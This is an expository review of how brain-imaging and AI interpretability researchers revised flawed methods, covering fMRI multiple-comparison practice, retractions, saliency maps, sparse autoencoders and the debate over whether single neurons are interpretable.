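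The replications' visibility probably explains much of the variation between 3% and 41%. The replications in von Hippel's study appeared as part of one large project, while Hardwicke and colleagues chose prominent ones. Holzmeister and colleagues describe a new tool that links each reference in Zotero, a program for storing references, to any known replications. This could help people who don't know about a replication, but it could not change the minds of those who know about it and choose not to cite it.

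### Why retractions have a larger effect

When a journal retracts a paper, it withdraws the paper as a source of knowledge. Kühberger, Streit and Scherndl (2022), in *Self-correction in science*, compared more than 3,000 retracted papers with a similar number of others from the same journals and years. Retracted papers fell from 4.85 citations a year to 1.93, while the others rose from 3.88 to 4.73. If the retracted papers had grown at the same rate as the others, they would have reached

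4.85 × 4.73/3.88 = 5.91 citations a year,

so retraction cut their citations by about 67%. Two earlier studies that Coupé and Reed review put the loss at 65% and 69%.

This may be partly because databases can mark the retracted paper itself, so a reader doesn't have to find a separate article. But the marking is unreliable. Kühberger and colleagues describe a paper that *Science* retracted in 2007, two years after publication. It had 232 citations before the retraction and has gained 1,192 since. In 2022, the journal's web page still didn't mark it as retracted, although the downloadable file did.

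*Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?* (2025) finds that media attention is associated with faster retraction but also with more citations afterwards. Some of those citations may be critical, and the attention may not have caused the faster retraction or the additional citations.

Retraction is rarely the right remedy for a flawed method. Journals retract papers for misconduct or for errors that invalidate their conclusions, but a flaw in fMRI software can make thousands of results doubtful without showing which are false.

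### When the original authors concede

*Editorial Decisions May Perpetuate Belief in Invalid Research Findings* (Eriksson and Simpson, 2013) reports two experiments, with 96 and 182 participants, in which people in the United States imagined a remarkable finding in social science and then a report that contradicted it. The experiments varied where the report appeared and whether the original authors accepted that it invalidated their finding. Participants then estimated the probability that the finding was correct.

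| Contradictory report | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| In a different journal, no concession | 79% | 59% |
| In the same journal, no concession | 50% | 41% |
| In a different journal, authors concede | 42% | 21% |
| In the same journal, authors concede | 16% | 14% |

A concession by the original authors lowered belief more than publication in the same journal did, and belief was lowest when both occurred. This is sensible, since they know their study well and have the most to lose by admitting an error.

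The size of the effect is less certain. Each participant rated all four versions and read the concessions last, so they could easily guess that a concession should matter. The participants were also members of the public judging an imaginary study. In a third experiment, Eriksson and Simpson recruited 73 people with at least a master's degree in a social science, described a real finding, and showed each person only one version. Belief fell by 21 percentage points when the failed replication was in the same journal and by 9 when it was in a lower-ranked one. Eriksson and Simpson did not test a concession on this group, so these experiments don't show how much one would change researchers' beliefs.

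Researchers rarely concede mistakes. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* collects statements from 13 psychologists explaining how they lost confidence in a finding they had published. An accompanying survey suggests that such doubts are common among researchers but seldom become public. Nichols is an exception, since he publicly corrected his own figure of 40,000 fMRI studies.

Admitting an error may do a researcher less harm than having someone else expose it. Coupé and Reed cite a study which found that after researchers had a paper retracted, citations to their earlier work fell by 6.9% a year, but not when they had reported the error themselves.

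### Fewer fMRI papers leave out the adjustment

Citations are a poor guide to whether researchers have stopped using a method. Finding out requires reading new papers and recording what the researchers did. Carp did this for 241 fMRI studies from 2007 to 2012, and 41% reported no formal adjustment for multiple tests. Yeung (2018), in *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies*, followed a similar procedure for papers from the first half of 2017. Of 388 papers, 17 (4.4%) reported unadjusted results. Yeung recorded the strictest threshold each paper used for its main results, which lowers the figure. This is unlikely to explain a difference of nearly 37 percentage points.

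Guo and colleagues found no adjustment in 19% of 100 studies, and Woo and colleagues in 6% of 814. Both surveys drew on leading journals from 2010 and 2011, within the period that Carp covered. Their figures differ from Carp's 41%, and from each other, because of which papers the researchers read and how they judged them, so they are not evidence of a steady fall from 41% to 4.4%.

Despite the fall to 4.4%, Yeung concluded that statistical practice had not changed since the early 2010s. He looked mainly at how researchers made the adjustment. Of the 270 papers that used cluster inference, 121 had a cluster-defining threshold looser than 0.001 and another 21 didn't report one, for a total of 53%, compared with about 61% in Woo and colleagues' survey. Samples were also still small, with a median of 33 people.

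Adding the 17 papers with no adjustment to these 142 gives 159 of the 388, or 41%, that may have let through too many false positives. This matches Carp's 41% by coincidence, because he counted only papers without any adjustment. Many researchers had evidently started to adjust, but with the loose settings that *Cluster failure* showed to be unreliable.

Yeung's conclusion still seems too pessimistic. Far fewer papers lacked any adjustment than in Carp's survey, and an adjusted result at a loose threshold is usually better than an unadjusted one. Comparing the thresholds in 125 journals with those in Woo's seven leading journals probably also hides some progress. Yeung collected his papers in July 2017, only a year after *Cluster failure* appeared, so many of the researchers must have finished their analyses before they could read it.

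Later evidence is less complete. *Neuroplasticity in Post-Stroke Aphasia*, a review of brain imaging in people who lost language after a stroke, found that most voxel-by-voxel analyses lacked an appropriate adjustment. This doesn't show that practice got worse after 2017, because the review covers one clinical topic and applies a stricter standard than Yeung did. Unlike Yeung, it also counts loose cluster-defining thresholds and arbitrary minimum cluster sizes as flaws.

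Researchers who combine published brain-imaging results changed faster. *Trends in the sample size, statistics, and contributions to the BrainMap database* (Yeung, Robertson and colleagues, 2022) examined 603 papers from 2010 to 2019 that used activation likelihood estimation, a way of finding where the locations reported in many studies converge. The most common adjustment had been to limit the false discovery rate voxel by voxel, which experts now consider unsuitable for this purpose because it allows too many false positives. From 2016, cluster inference with a familywise adjustment quickly replaced it. Most of these researchers use the same program, GingerALE, so the switch probably took little effort. But the share of papers with unadjusted results also rose over the decade.

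### A defence of lenient thresholds and how researchers used it

In 2009, while others were using the dead salmon study to argue for stricter statistics, Lieberman and Cunningham published a defence of lenient thresholds. They argued that strict adjustments miss too many real effects, and that missing an effect is worse than reporting a false one, because later studies and meta-analyses can weed out false positives but a meta-analysis can't include effects that were never published. Lieberman also defended social neuroscience in the "voodoo correlations" dispute that year.

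They recommended counting a region as active if at least 10 (or, in another version, 20) adjoining voxels each had p < 0.005. In their simulations, this gave roughly the same protection as limiting the false discovery rate to 5%. The simulated scans had voxels of 3.5 × 3.5 × 5 mm and a 6 mm blur.

By September 2023, 1,013 papers had cited the defence. Yeung (2024), in *A citation analysis of (f)MRI papers that cited Lieberman and Cunningham (2009)*, read the 225 original research articles among them from 2019 to 2022. In 152, the researchers cited it to justify their own statistical threshold:

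| Threshold used | Articles |
|---|---|
| p < 0.005 and 10 voxels, as recommended | 15 |
| p < 0.005 and 20 voxels, as recommended | 15 |
| A different combination of p-value and cluster size | 78 |
| A standard adjustment for multiple tests | 44 |

Only 30 of the 152 used a threshold that the paper recommends. Of the 78 that used a different combination, 51 gave no reason for it. The most common choices were p < 0.001 with either 10 or 50 voxels.

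The scans rarely resembled the simulated ones. Of the 108 articles that used either a recommended threshold or a different combination, two had about the same voxel size as the simulated scans and 26 had the same blur. None matched the recommended threshold, voxel size and blur together.

The mismatch matters because a rule that counts voxels sets a smaller minimum volume when the voxels are smaller. Ten of the simulated voxels fill about 613 cubic millimetres, but ten 3 mm voxels fill 270 and ten 2 mm voxels fill 80, so a much smaller patch of noise can pass. Many of the researchers also used an 8 mm blur, which makes noise form larger clumps.

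Such rules had already done badly in Eklund and colleagues' tests on resting scans. Yeung notes that even a rule of p < 0.001 and ten voxels gave a familywise error rate of 60–90% in those tests with nearly all the common software options. Any cluster that passes at p < 0.001 also passes at p < 0.005 with the same minimum size, so the more lenient rule would have done at least as badly on those scans.

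In 14 of the 78 articles, researchers departed from the recommendation by using software to calculate the minimum cluster size, usually by simulation, and some of their adjustments may have been sound. Other researchers cited the 2009 paper for thresholds in EEG, which records electrical activity at the scalp, or in other methods that Lieberman and Cunningham had not simulated.

The paper's argument about balancing false positives against missed effects may have spread more widely than its rule. In 67 of the 225 articles, researchers mentioned this "balance" when they cited the paper. They could repeat the argument without checking whether the simulations applied to their own scans.

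Yeung selected articles because they cited this defence, so his figures don't measure how common lenient thresholds are in fMRI research. They are compatible with the low share of unadjusted papers in 2017. They also show that citation counts can be a misleading measure of practice, since 44 of the articles cited a defence of unadjusted thresholds to justify an adjusted one.

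## How views of saliency maps, sparse autoencoders and neurons were revised

Yeung read several hundred fMRI papers, recorded what each had done, and found that most researchers had stopped reporting unadjusted results. Interpretability research seems to lack a similar survey, so we have to judge how quickly its researchers correct errors from dated events. The histories of saliency maps, SAEs and the study of single neurons provide such events, and they overlap. Researchers turned to SAEs mainly because they believed that single neurons mix unrelated concepts. In October 2026, one of the people who had established that belief argued that he and others had misread the evidence.

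### Saliency maps in medical imaging

Researchers had about four years to adopt guided backpropagation, introduced in 2014, before Adebayo and colleagues reported in 2018 that it failed their tests. Medical researchers continued to use saliency maps. A doctor whose software reports pneumonia will want to know where in the lungs it is, and a coloured map seems to show this.

*Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2021) tested eight saliency methods on chest X-rays. Each map was scored from 0 to 1 on how well it matched the area that radiologists had marked. For collapsed lungs, the best method scored 0.224, compared with 0.404 for a network trained to outline the abnormality. For pneumonia, the figures were 0.519 and 0.596. The specialised networks had an advantage because they were trained on outlines, while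 the classifiers behind the saliency maps were trained only on diagnoses. But Arun and colleagues also repeated the test of randomising the network's weights, and five of the eight methods failed it on the collapsed-lung images and two on the pneumonia images.

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) compared seven methods with radiologists on ten conditions. GradCAM generally did best, but all seven were significantly worse than the radiologists at locating the conditions. GradCAM fell furthest short on abnormalities that were small or had complicated shapes. It had passed the 2018 tests, so a map can depend on what the network learned and still be a poor guide to where the disease is.

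But a poor match with the radiologists doesn't prove that a map is unfaithful. Suppose a network recognises collapsed lungs by the drain that doctors insert to treat them. A faithful map would highlight the drain and score badly, while a map that highlighted the lung would score well but hide the network's reliance on the drain. Localisation studies therefore show whether doctors can use the maps to find disease, but can't show by themselves whether the maps explain the network.

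Counting the researchers who kept using the methods that failed is much harder. Counting medical papers with saliency maps would not be enough, because many use GradCAM or plain gradients, which passed the tests. Someone would have to record the exact method in each paper, before and after 2018, and allow for the later argument over whether the tests were fair. Nauta and colleagues found very few explanation papers that used the randomisation test, but their survey ended in 2020, which left little time for the test to spread. In December 2025, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* still listed this kind of method among the influential ones that can give plausible explanations of random networks.

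### The rise of sparse autoencoders

The case for SAEs began with the hypothesis of superposition. If a network must represent more concepts than it has neurons, it may use each neuron for several unrelated concepts that rarely occur together and so seldom interfere. Reading single neurons would then not work, and researchers would first have to separate the concepts with a second model.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published the most influential demonstration, *Towards Monosemanticity*, in October 2023. They studied a small one-layer language model in which a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. When a human rater scored neurons and SAE features out of 14 for how well they fitted a clear description, the median neuron scored 0 and the median feature 12. Anthropic said the main obstacle was now engineering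 rather than science, and in 2024 it trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* describes an interface that the start-up Goodfire released for adjusting the features of another company's model.

An early objection was that SAEs leave out too much of the model. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024), a series of forum posts by an interpretability researcher, noted that when researchers replace a model's activations at one layer with the SAE's version of them, the model usually predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

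Papers had reported this damage as a change in loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, which made it look small. If every tenfold increase in computing power removes 30% of the loss that training can still remove, a model with 0.50 of such loss left would have had 0.50/0.70 = 0.71 with a tenth of the computing power. An SAE that adds 0.21 to the loss would therefore cancel the benefit of a tenfold increase. Yet 0.21 looks minor next to the several points that deleting the layer might add. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied that the point seemed true but that converting loss into computing power is difficult. He guessed that SAEs could be useful anyway.

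### Practical tests in 2025

Researchers then began to compare SAEs with simpler tools on tasks where success is measurable. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested them on Google's Gemma 2 models at detecting whether a text contains a given concept and at steering, which means pushing the model's activations in some direction so that its output features the concept.

A simple method for detecting a concept takes the average activation on texts with the concept and subtracts the average on texts without it. This difference had an average AUROC of about 0.94, where guessing gives 0.5. SAE features chosen by their written descriptions scored about 0.70. When the task was to steer the model towards a concept, SAEs scored about 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 2, while asking the model in the prompt to include the concept scored about 0.89.

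The SAEs did poorly at detection partly because the feature descriptions were unreliable. When the researchers used labelled examples to choose the feature, the SAEs' AUROC rose to about 0.92, so the features often contained the information even when their descriptions didn't help find it. Better labels did not improve steering, where the score stayed about as low.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested SAEs in conditions where they might be expected to help. They trained probes on 113 classification data sets, sometimes with very few examples, wrong labels, or test data unlike the training data. For each data set, they chose the most promising probe from a group of ordinary methods, then chose again with SAE-based probes added to the group. SAE probes performed best on some data sets, but adding them gave no consistent improvement overall.

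Google DeepMind's interpretability team had worked extensively on SAEs and released a large collection of them in 2024. In March 2025 it published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, which compared ways of detecting harmful requests, including kinds absent from the training examples. An ordinary linear probe detected them almost perfectly. Probes restricted to a few SAE features could fit the kinds of request in the training examples but did distinctly worse on new kinds. The team made SAE research a lower priority.

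The comparison behind the score of 0.70 in *AxBench* is arguably unfair to SAEs, because an SAE learns without labels while a probe is trained with them. That difference doesn't explain the other two results, where the SAE-based probes also had labels.

### The case for SAEs as a means of discovery

The features an SAE learns also vary between training runs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. In SAEs with about 131,000 features each, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features were shared between runs. This weakens the hope that an SAE would give a complete list of the concepts in a network, though different runs may still give useful partial lists.

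Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) accepted the negative results and argued for a narrower role for SAEs in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. Researchers can only train a probe for a concept they have already thought of, whereas an SAE can suggest concepts that nobody had in mind, for example by showing which features are more common in headlines that people click on than in those they ignore. Some of the same researchers developed a tool for this purpose. On real text, it produced about twice as many statistically significant findings as competing methods, and it used much less computation than recent methods that rely on language models.

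Dependence on the starting values does less harm when SAEs are used to generate hypotheses. If a feature in one SAE leads a researcher to suspect that questions get more clicks, and another SAE has no such feature, the researcher can still test the idea by counting clicks on new headlines. The method should be judged by how many of its hypotheses pass such tests, compared with those from a language model given the same headlines. This defence works best when the aim is to study text. If the aim is to explain a network, a feature that predicts clicks could still come from the text alone, as many features of randomised language models do.

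### Google DeepMind's change of strategy

The DeepMind team's doubts went beyond SAEs. In December 2025 it announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that over the previous year it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now preferred to work on problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI, and measured progress on proxy tasks, which are testable stand-ins for those problems. The team also recommended "method minimalism", which means first trying prompting, probes, steering or reading the model's written reasoning, and designing a new method only when these fail.

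In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) described Anthropic research on whether Claude Sonnet could tell that it was being tested, in which simple steering worked better than complex methods.

A critic replied in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* that this strategy will select for methods that improve the score, whether or not they produce any understanding. Interpretability methods are resource-intensive, and under the new rules they have to compete with methods that don't examine the model's internals.

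Both sides have a point. A method can fail a proxy task, whereas a list of features with plausible names offers no such test, and a method that loses to a prompt is probably not worth using for that purpose. But success on a task is weak evidence that an explanation is correct. The ROME edits changed facts successfully in layers where tracing had found nothing, and a probe can detect harmful requests from information that the model does not use. This may not matter to a laboratory that only wants to catch harmful requests, but it does matter to one that wants to know why the model complied with a request.

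SAEs remain in use. Goodfire withdrew its SAE interface in February 2026, though a company can drop a product for reasons unrelated to its scientific merit. Shone and Dunlap still listed SAEs and similar models among the main kinds of tools that most researchers use in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), and said that few tools use neurons. No one seems to have counted how many groups switched away from SAEs after the tests of 2025.

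### The neuron for cats and cars

The best-known example of a neuron that mixes concepts is number 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. It responds strongly to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. *Zoom In*, a 2020 paper by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and their colleagues, discussed such neurons and described a circuit that seemed to spread information about cars into a group of neurons for dogs. These examples convinced many researchers that superposition was real.

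On 15 October 2026 Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, withdrew that interpretation in an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that the neurons were sensible and the tools for viewing them were poor. He calls the essay informal and its main claim a working hypothesis.

According to Gao Yunyi (2026), writing in Chinese for the technology site Leiphone, Cammarata's team reinterpreted the cat and car neuron by looking at what suppresses it as well as what activates it. The neuron is activated by V shapes, including the pointed face of a fox, flames, the front of a car and the spray from a fireboat, and suppressed by balls, wheels, round faces and other round things. The older interpretation had relied on feature visualisations, which Geirhos and colleagues later showed could mislead. InceptionV1's training photographs included so many cats and dogs that the software tended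 to add whiskers and fur to any image it was optimising.

The team reinterpreted the dog neurons in a similar way. According to Gao, these neurons respond to objects that face the camera and look the same on both sides, as many dogs and cars do in photographs. Cammarata adds that no later part of the network uses the combination in which the car was supposedly hidden. He knows of no other published circuit of that kind, so an important part of the case for superposition had depended on a single example.

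Cammarata also tested whether networks pack unrelated concepts together because they have too few neurons. If so, removing neurons should make the packing worse. He cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. Gao reports that all ten were interpretable but broader. For example, one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten that had each detected curves at a different angle. When Cammarata modernised the network's architecture without changing its size or training data, the share of easily interpretable neurons in the last layer rose from almost none to 99–100%.

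The retraining experiment is the strongest evidence here, because superposition predicted a different result. But it concerns a layer that detects simple shapes, which blend into one another in a way that people's names or historical dates do not. The V shape is weaker evidence, because Cammarata's team arrived at it by looking at images that activate the neuron, which is also how people arrived at cats and cars. One test would be to show the network round-faced cats, and V shapes unrelated to animals or vehicles, and see whether the neuron responds to the shape.

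### Neurons in language models

Cammarata reports preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B that treat a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles, because they can have different meanings. Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and his team did not yet understand 2–4%. In 2023, researchers on an OpenAI project he had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by their most generous measure. The models and tools were different, so the rise from 1.7% to 90% doesn't measure how much neurons themselves have changed.

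Cammarata notes that the 90% figure also depends on what counts as one job, and warns against treating it as precise. For example, one neuron is most active on text about the *Titanic*, but is also weakly active on text about steam engines and voyages in general. Someone who looks only at its strong activations will find one topic instead of several related ones.

Gao explains many of the remaining mixtures by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops new uses from old ones during training. A neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Observing each step during training would be good evidence of this. Without such evidence, the idea is dangerously flexible, because a person can connect almost any two topics in three or four steps. Gao gives an example that links rapeseed flowers to broccoli through yellow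 things, round things and dogs in flower fields.

Two other groups have obtained results that favour neurons. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits built from neurons need about as few components as circuits built from SAE features. Arora and Wu had also led *AxBench*, in which SAEs did badly.

Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, but anyone who looked only at the inputs would think the neuron mixed unrelated concepts. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that making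 a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

The 1% figure measures what a neuron contributes, while Cammarata's 90% measures mostly what activates it. The neuron for "John" does well when judged by its contribution but may look like a mixture when judged by what activates it.

Neurons also proved fairly useful in practice. Shone and Dunlap, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), selected neurons without training and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, they did about as well as trained methods.

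### Objections to the new view

The essay attracted much praise and some sharp criticism. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report based on an article in MIT Technology Review, quotes several critics. Chris Potts of Stanford University, another of the researchers behind *AxBench*, considered the essay little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals, and thought the essay would mislead the public about the state of the field. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026), Nanda complained that Cammarata stretches the word "readable" too far.

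Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right, although they look contradictory. A description such as "active on text about the *Titanic*" gives one neuron's role but doesn't explain how thousands of neurons together produce an answer, just as defining every word in a contract doesn't explain what the contract requires.

Potts's objection has been weaker since Goodfire published a technical companion in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations for each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Given a neuron's description, a language model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The descriptions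 could also be used to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons mix unrelated concepts.

Even with 95% accuracy, most of the passages a description picks may not activate the neuron. If a neuron is strongly active in one passage out of 100, and the description is right 95% of the time both for passages that activate it and for those that don't, then out of 10,000 passages it will correctly pick 95 and wrongly pick 495, so only 16% of the chosen passages would activate the neuron. Random text is also an easy comparison, because a description that mentions ships will separate passages about the *Titanic* from recipes but may not separate them from passages about the *Lusitania*.

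*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), by a group posting as inneratom-ai, questioned the other main result. It measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep active per token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three families of ordinary models tested, by factors of 1.4 to 6.1.

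Even if 90% of those 286,000 neurons had clear descriptions, about 28,600 would not, and an analyst would still have to work out how the others fit together. inneratom-ai also found that the model Goodfire tested keeps about 18% of its active neurons, not 8%, once the count includes an expert that processes every token. These results concern how many neurons there are to read, and they do not show that individual neurons are hard to read.

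Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, falls between the two camps. She expects something like superposition in the residual stream, the running total that all layers share, but not in the MLP neurons, where interference between concepts would cause too much noise. If she is right, Cammarata could be correct about neurons, but researchers would still need to separate the concepts in the residual stream.

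Goodfire has a commercial interest in the answer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* (2026) reports that Goodfire held talks with OpenAI about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. This commercial interest is a reason to want tests by outsiders, and inneratom-ai have announced a study of the 90% claim.

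### A test that could settle the dispute

A good test would need a comparison that most of the published figures lack. BERT's neurons and random mixtures of them looked equally meaningful to Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators, so a high score for neurons means little until someone scores random directions and SAE features in the same way. The researchers could proceed as follows:

1. Draw 200 neurons, 200 random directions and 200 SAE features at random from the same layers, and hide from everyone involved which is which.
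2. Have one language model write a description of each, with the same limit on length, from one collection of text.
3. Collect new passages from other sources, covering weak as well as strong activations, along with near misses that fit the description's general topic but not its details.
4. Have a second model predict the activation on each new passage from the description alone.

If the predictions were much better for neurons than for random directions, that would support the claim that neurons are natural units. If they were also as good as those for SAE features, there would be little reason to train SAEs just to get readable parts. If all three did equally well, the apparent meaning would come largely from the structure of the text, as it did in BERT. The descriptions need a length limit because one long enough to list every pattern a neuron responds to could make any mixture look orderly.

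The choice of passages could decide the result. The forum post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) proposes testing neurons on unusual inputs, such as nonsense, prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. Safety researchers care most about such inputs, and descriptions written from ordinary web text are most likely to fail on them. The post also suggests that, at a minimum, an explanation should help people predict the model's behaviour better than they could by reading the prompt.

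This experiment could settle whether neurons are readable, but settling Hilton's objection would require researchers to predict what whole models do from descriptions of their parts.

### How long the revisions took

| | Began | Early critique | First documented change in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 2014 | 2018 | Not measured |
| SAEs for language models | October 2023 | July 2024 | March 2025, at Google DeepMind |
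| The cat and car neuron as evidence of unrelated concepts | 2020 | 2026 | Still in dispute |

A serious critique took about four years to appear for guided backpropagation, nine months for SAEs and more than six years for the neuron. The entries in the last column can't be compared this way, because one laboratory's decision in 2025 doesn't show that the whole field changed. Many groups may have kept using SAEs for good reasons, and others may have dropped them without saying so.

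SAEs probably drew criticism sooner than saliency maps did because a small number of well-connected groups used them and read the same forums. SAEs can also be compared with probes and prompts on scored tasks. Saliency maps spread to hospitals and other places whose researchers had less reason to follow arguments at machine learning conferences.

The neuron case is the most surprising of the three, because InceptionV1 was public throughout and anyone could have shown it pictures of flames or foxes. Easy access to a network evidently doesn't ensure that someone will recheck a famous example, especially one that supports a theory most of the field accepts. The challenge eventually came from Cammarata, who had helped make the example famous, much as DeepMind's team published the case against its own focus on SAEs. His reversal was easier than most admissions of error because it came with a striking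 new claim of his own.

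## Which reforms worked in brain imaging

Brain-imaging researchers have repeatedly counted how many published papers use each method, and these counts help show which reforms worked. A reform is said here to have worked if practice changed afterwards, or if error rates fell when researchers tested the new method on data with no effect. The evidence is best for changes to the analysis software and the sharing of scans. There is less evidence for journal rules, reporting guidelines and preregistration, and stricter statistics also have a drawback.

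### Default settings

Cluster inference produces far fewer false positives with a cluster-defining threshold of 0.001 than with one of 0.01. In the early 2010s, the default threshold was 0.001 in SPM and 0.01 in FSL. AFNI's program calculated cluster size limits for a range of thresholds, so the researcher had to pick one.

The table shows the share of cluster analyses with a threshold of 0.001 or stricter. The first column comes from counts that Nichols posted on NISOx, and the second from Yeung's survey.

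| Package | Papers from 2010–11 | Papers from 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| SPM | 74% (222 of 298) | 71% |
| AFNI | 26% (15 of 57) | 38% |
| FSL | 21% (14 of 68) | 23% |

Most researchers seem to have kept their software's default threshold. In 2010–11, 206 of the 298 SPM papers used exactly 0.001, and 44 of the 68 FSL papers used exactly 0.01. The most common threshold in AFNI papers was 0.005, which 24 of 57 used, but only one FSL paper used it. That difference would be hard to explain if researchers had chosen thresholds on their merits.

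Nichols noted that permutation tests were rare in fMRI, where researchers had to select them, whereas FSL used them by default for analyses of brain structure. In Yeung's survey, only 6 of the 270 cluster analyses used permutation tests.

None of this proves that defaults cause the difference, because nobody assigned researchers to packages at random. A laboratory may have picked both its software and its threshold because its senior members learned them as students. Courses and shared scripts for each package would pass on a threshold even if the software had no default.

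The changes between the two surveys are harder to interpret. AFNI's rise from 26% to 38% could be chance, since the second survey had at most 71 AFNI papers and the difference has a standard error of at least 8 percentage points. Nichols also left out papers that didn't report a threshold, while Yeung seems to have included them, which would make the 2017 figures slightly too low by comparison.

### What FSL and AFNI changed

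The best test of the effect of defaults would be to change one and leave the others alone. FSL's developers did this on 25 April 2017, about ten months after *Cluster failure* appeared. According to FSL's release history, version 5.0.10 changed the default threshold to a z-score of 3.1. Pure noise exceeds that score in about 1 voxel in 1,000, compared with about 11 in 1,000 for the old default of 2.3.

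If defaults matter, the share of FSL papers using a threshold of 0.001 should have risen steeply over the next few years, while the share of SPM papers using it stayed about the same. A survey of papers from 2019 or later could show whether this happened, but Yeung's can't, because he collected his papers less than three months after the release.

The advice to use 0.001 was much older than the new default. A reply on FSL's mailing list, reposted by the York brain-imaging centre YNiC, told someone who wanted to use a z threshold of 1.7 that nothing could justify it. Noise exceeds that threshold in about 1 voxel in 22. The reply cited work from 2003 and 2010 that had already recommended 0.001 as the limit, and Woo and colleagues repeated the recommendation in *Cluster-extent based thresholding in fMRI analyses* (2014). Yet only about a fifth of FSL papers followed it in either survey, so publishing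 the advice evidently had little effect.

AFNI's developers changed the calculation itself. They logged the May 2015 repair of the 15-year-old bug as a "minor" change, and by early 2017 they had added two larger ones. The first was the more realistic model of noise, which lowered error rates but left them above 5% for tasks with long blocks. Cox and colleagues suspect the rates stayed high partly because long blocks pick up more of the slow fluctuations in the scans, which are smoother than the fast ones.

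The second was a permutation option, which sets the minimum cluster size from 10,000 randomised maps. On resting scans from Beijing, it kept the error rate close to 5% at every threshold up to 0.01.

*Equitable Thresholding And Clustering (ETAC)* (Cox, 2017) presented another method with the same 5% target. *Cluster Failure Revisited* reports that ETAC performs better than the new noise model. By 2018 all three main packages offered permutation tests for comparing groups. BrainVoyager, a smaller package, added a plugin for them in July 2017.

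The new options therefore work on data with no effect, but they only help researchers who use them. *Progression from mild cognitive impairment to dementia in Alzheimer's disease* used AFNI's new noise model because AFNI's developers recommended it, and set a threshold of 0.001 for the main analysis. It also reported a second analysis at 0.01, and described both thresholds as common in work with AFNI. So researchers can adopt the better noise model and still report results at the looser threshold, though one paper can't show how common this is.

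### Journal rules

Journals have more power than software developers, because they can refuse to publish an analysis. In *Minimum statistical standards for submissions to Neuroimage: Clinical* (2016), Roiser, Linden and colleagues announced that their journal would normally return papers without review if the conclusions rested on unadjusted p-values or on rules of thumb such as p < 0.005 with at least ten voxels. They would make exceptions only in rare cases, such as exploratory studies of very unusual patients.

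The rules also covered circular analysis. Searching a small region instead of the whole brain allows a more lenient adjustment, but some researchers had drawn the region around the strongest voxel after seeing the results. The journal would not consider papers that did this, and it required researchers to state how they had chosen their regions.

Testing several regions separately causes a related problem. Roiser and colleagues warned that testing ten regions raises the familywise error rate about tenfold. For independent tests at the 5% level, the increase is about eightfold, to 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰), which is still far too high.

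They were more lenient about cluster inference. For researchers who didn't use permutation, they encouraged a threshold stricter than 0.01 but did not require it. A paper that used FSL's old default could therefore still meet the standard, even though the editorial cites *Cluster failure*, which had appeared earlier that summer.

The rule may also have changed less than it seems. The editors wrote that reviewers already responded badly to every paper that fell short of these standards, and that they introduced the rule to save everyone work. If so, the journal was already rejecting many of these papers, and researchers could submit them elsewhere. Measuring the rule's effect would require comparing the journal's papers from before and after 2016 with those of similar journals that had no such rule, and ideally finding out where the rejected papers went.

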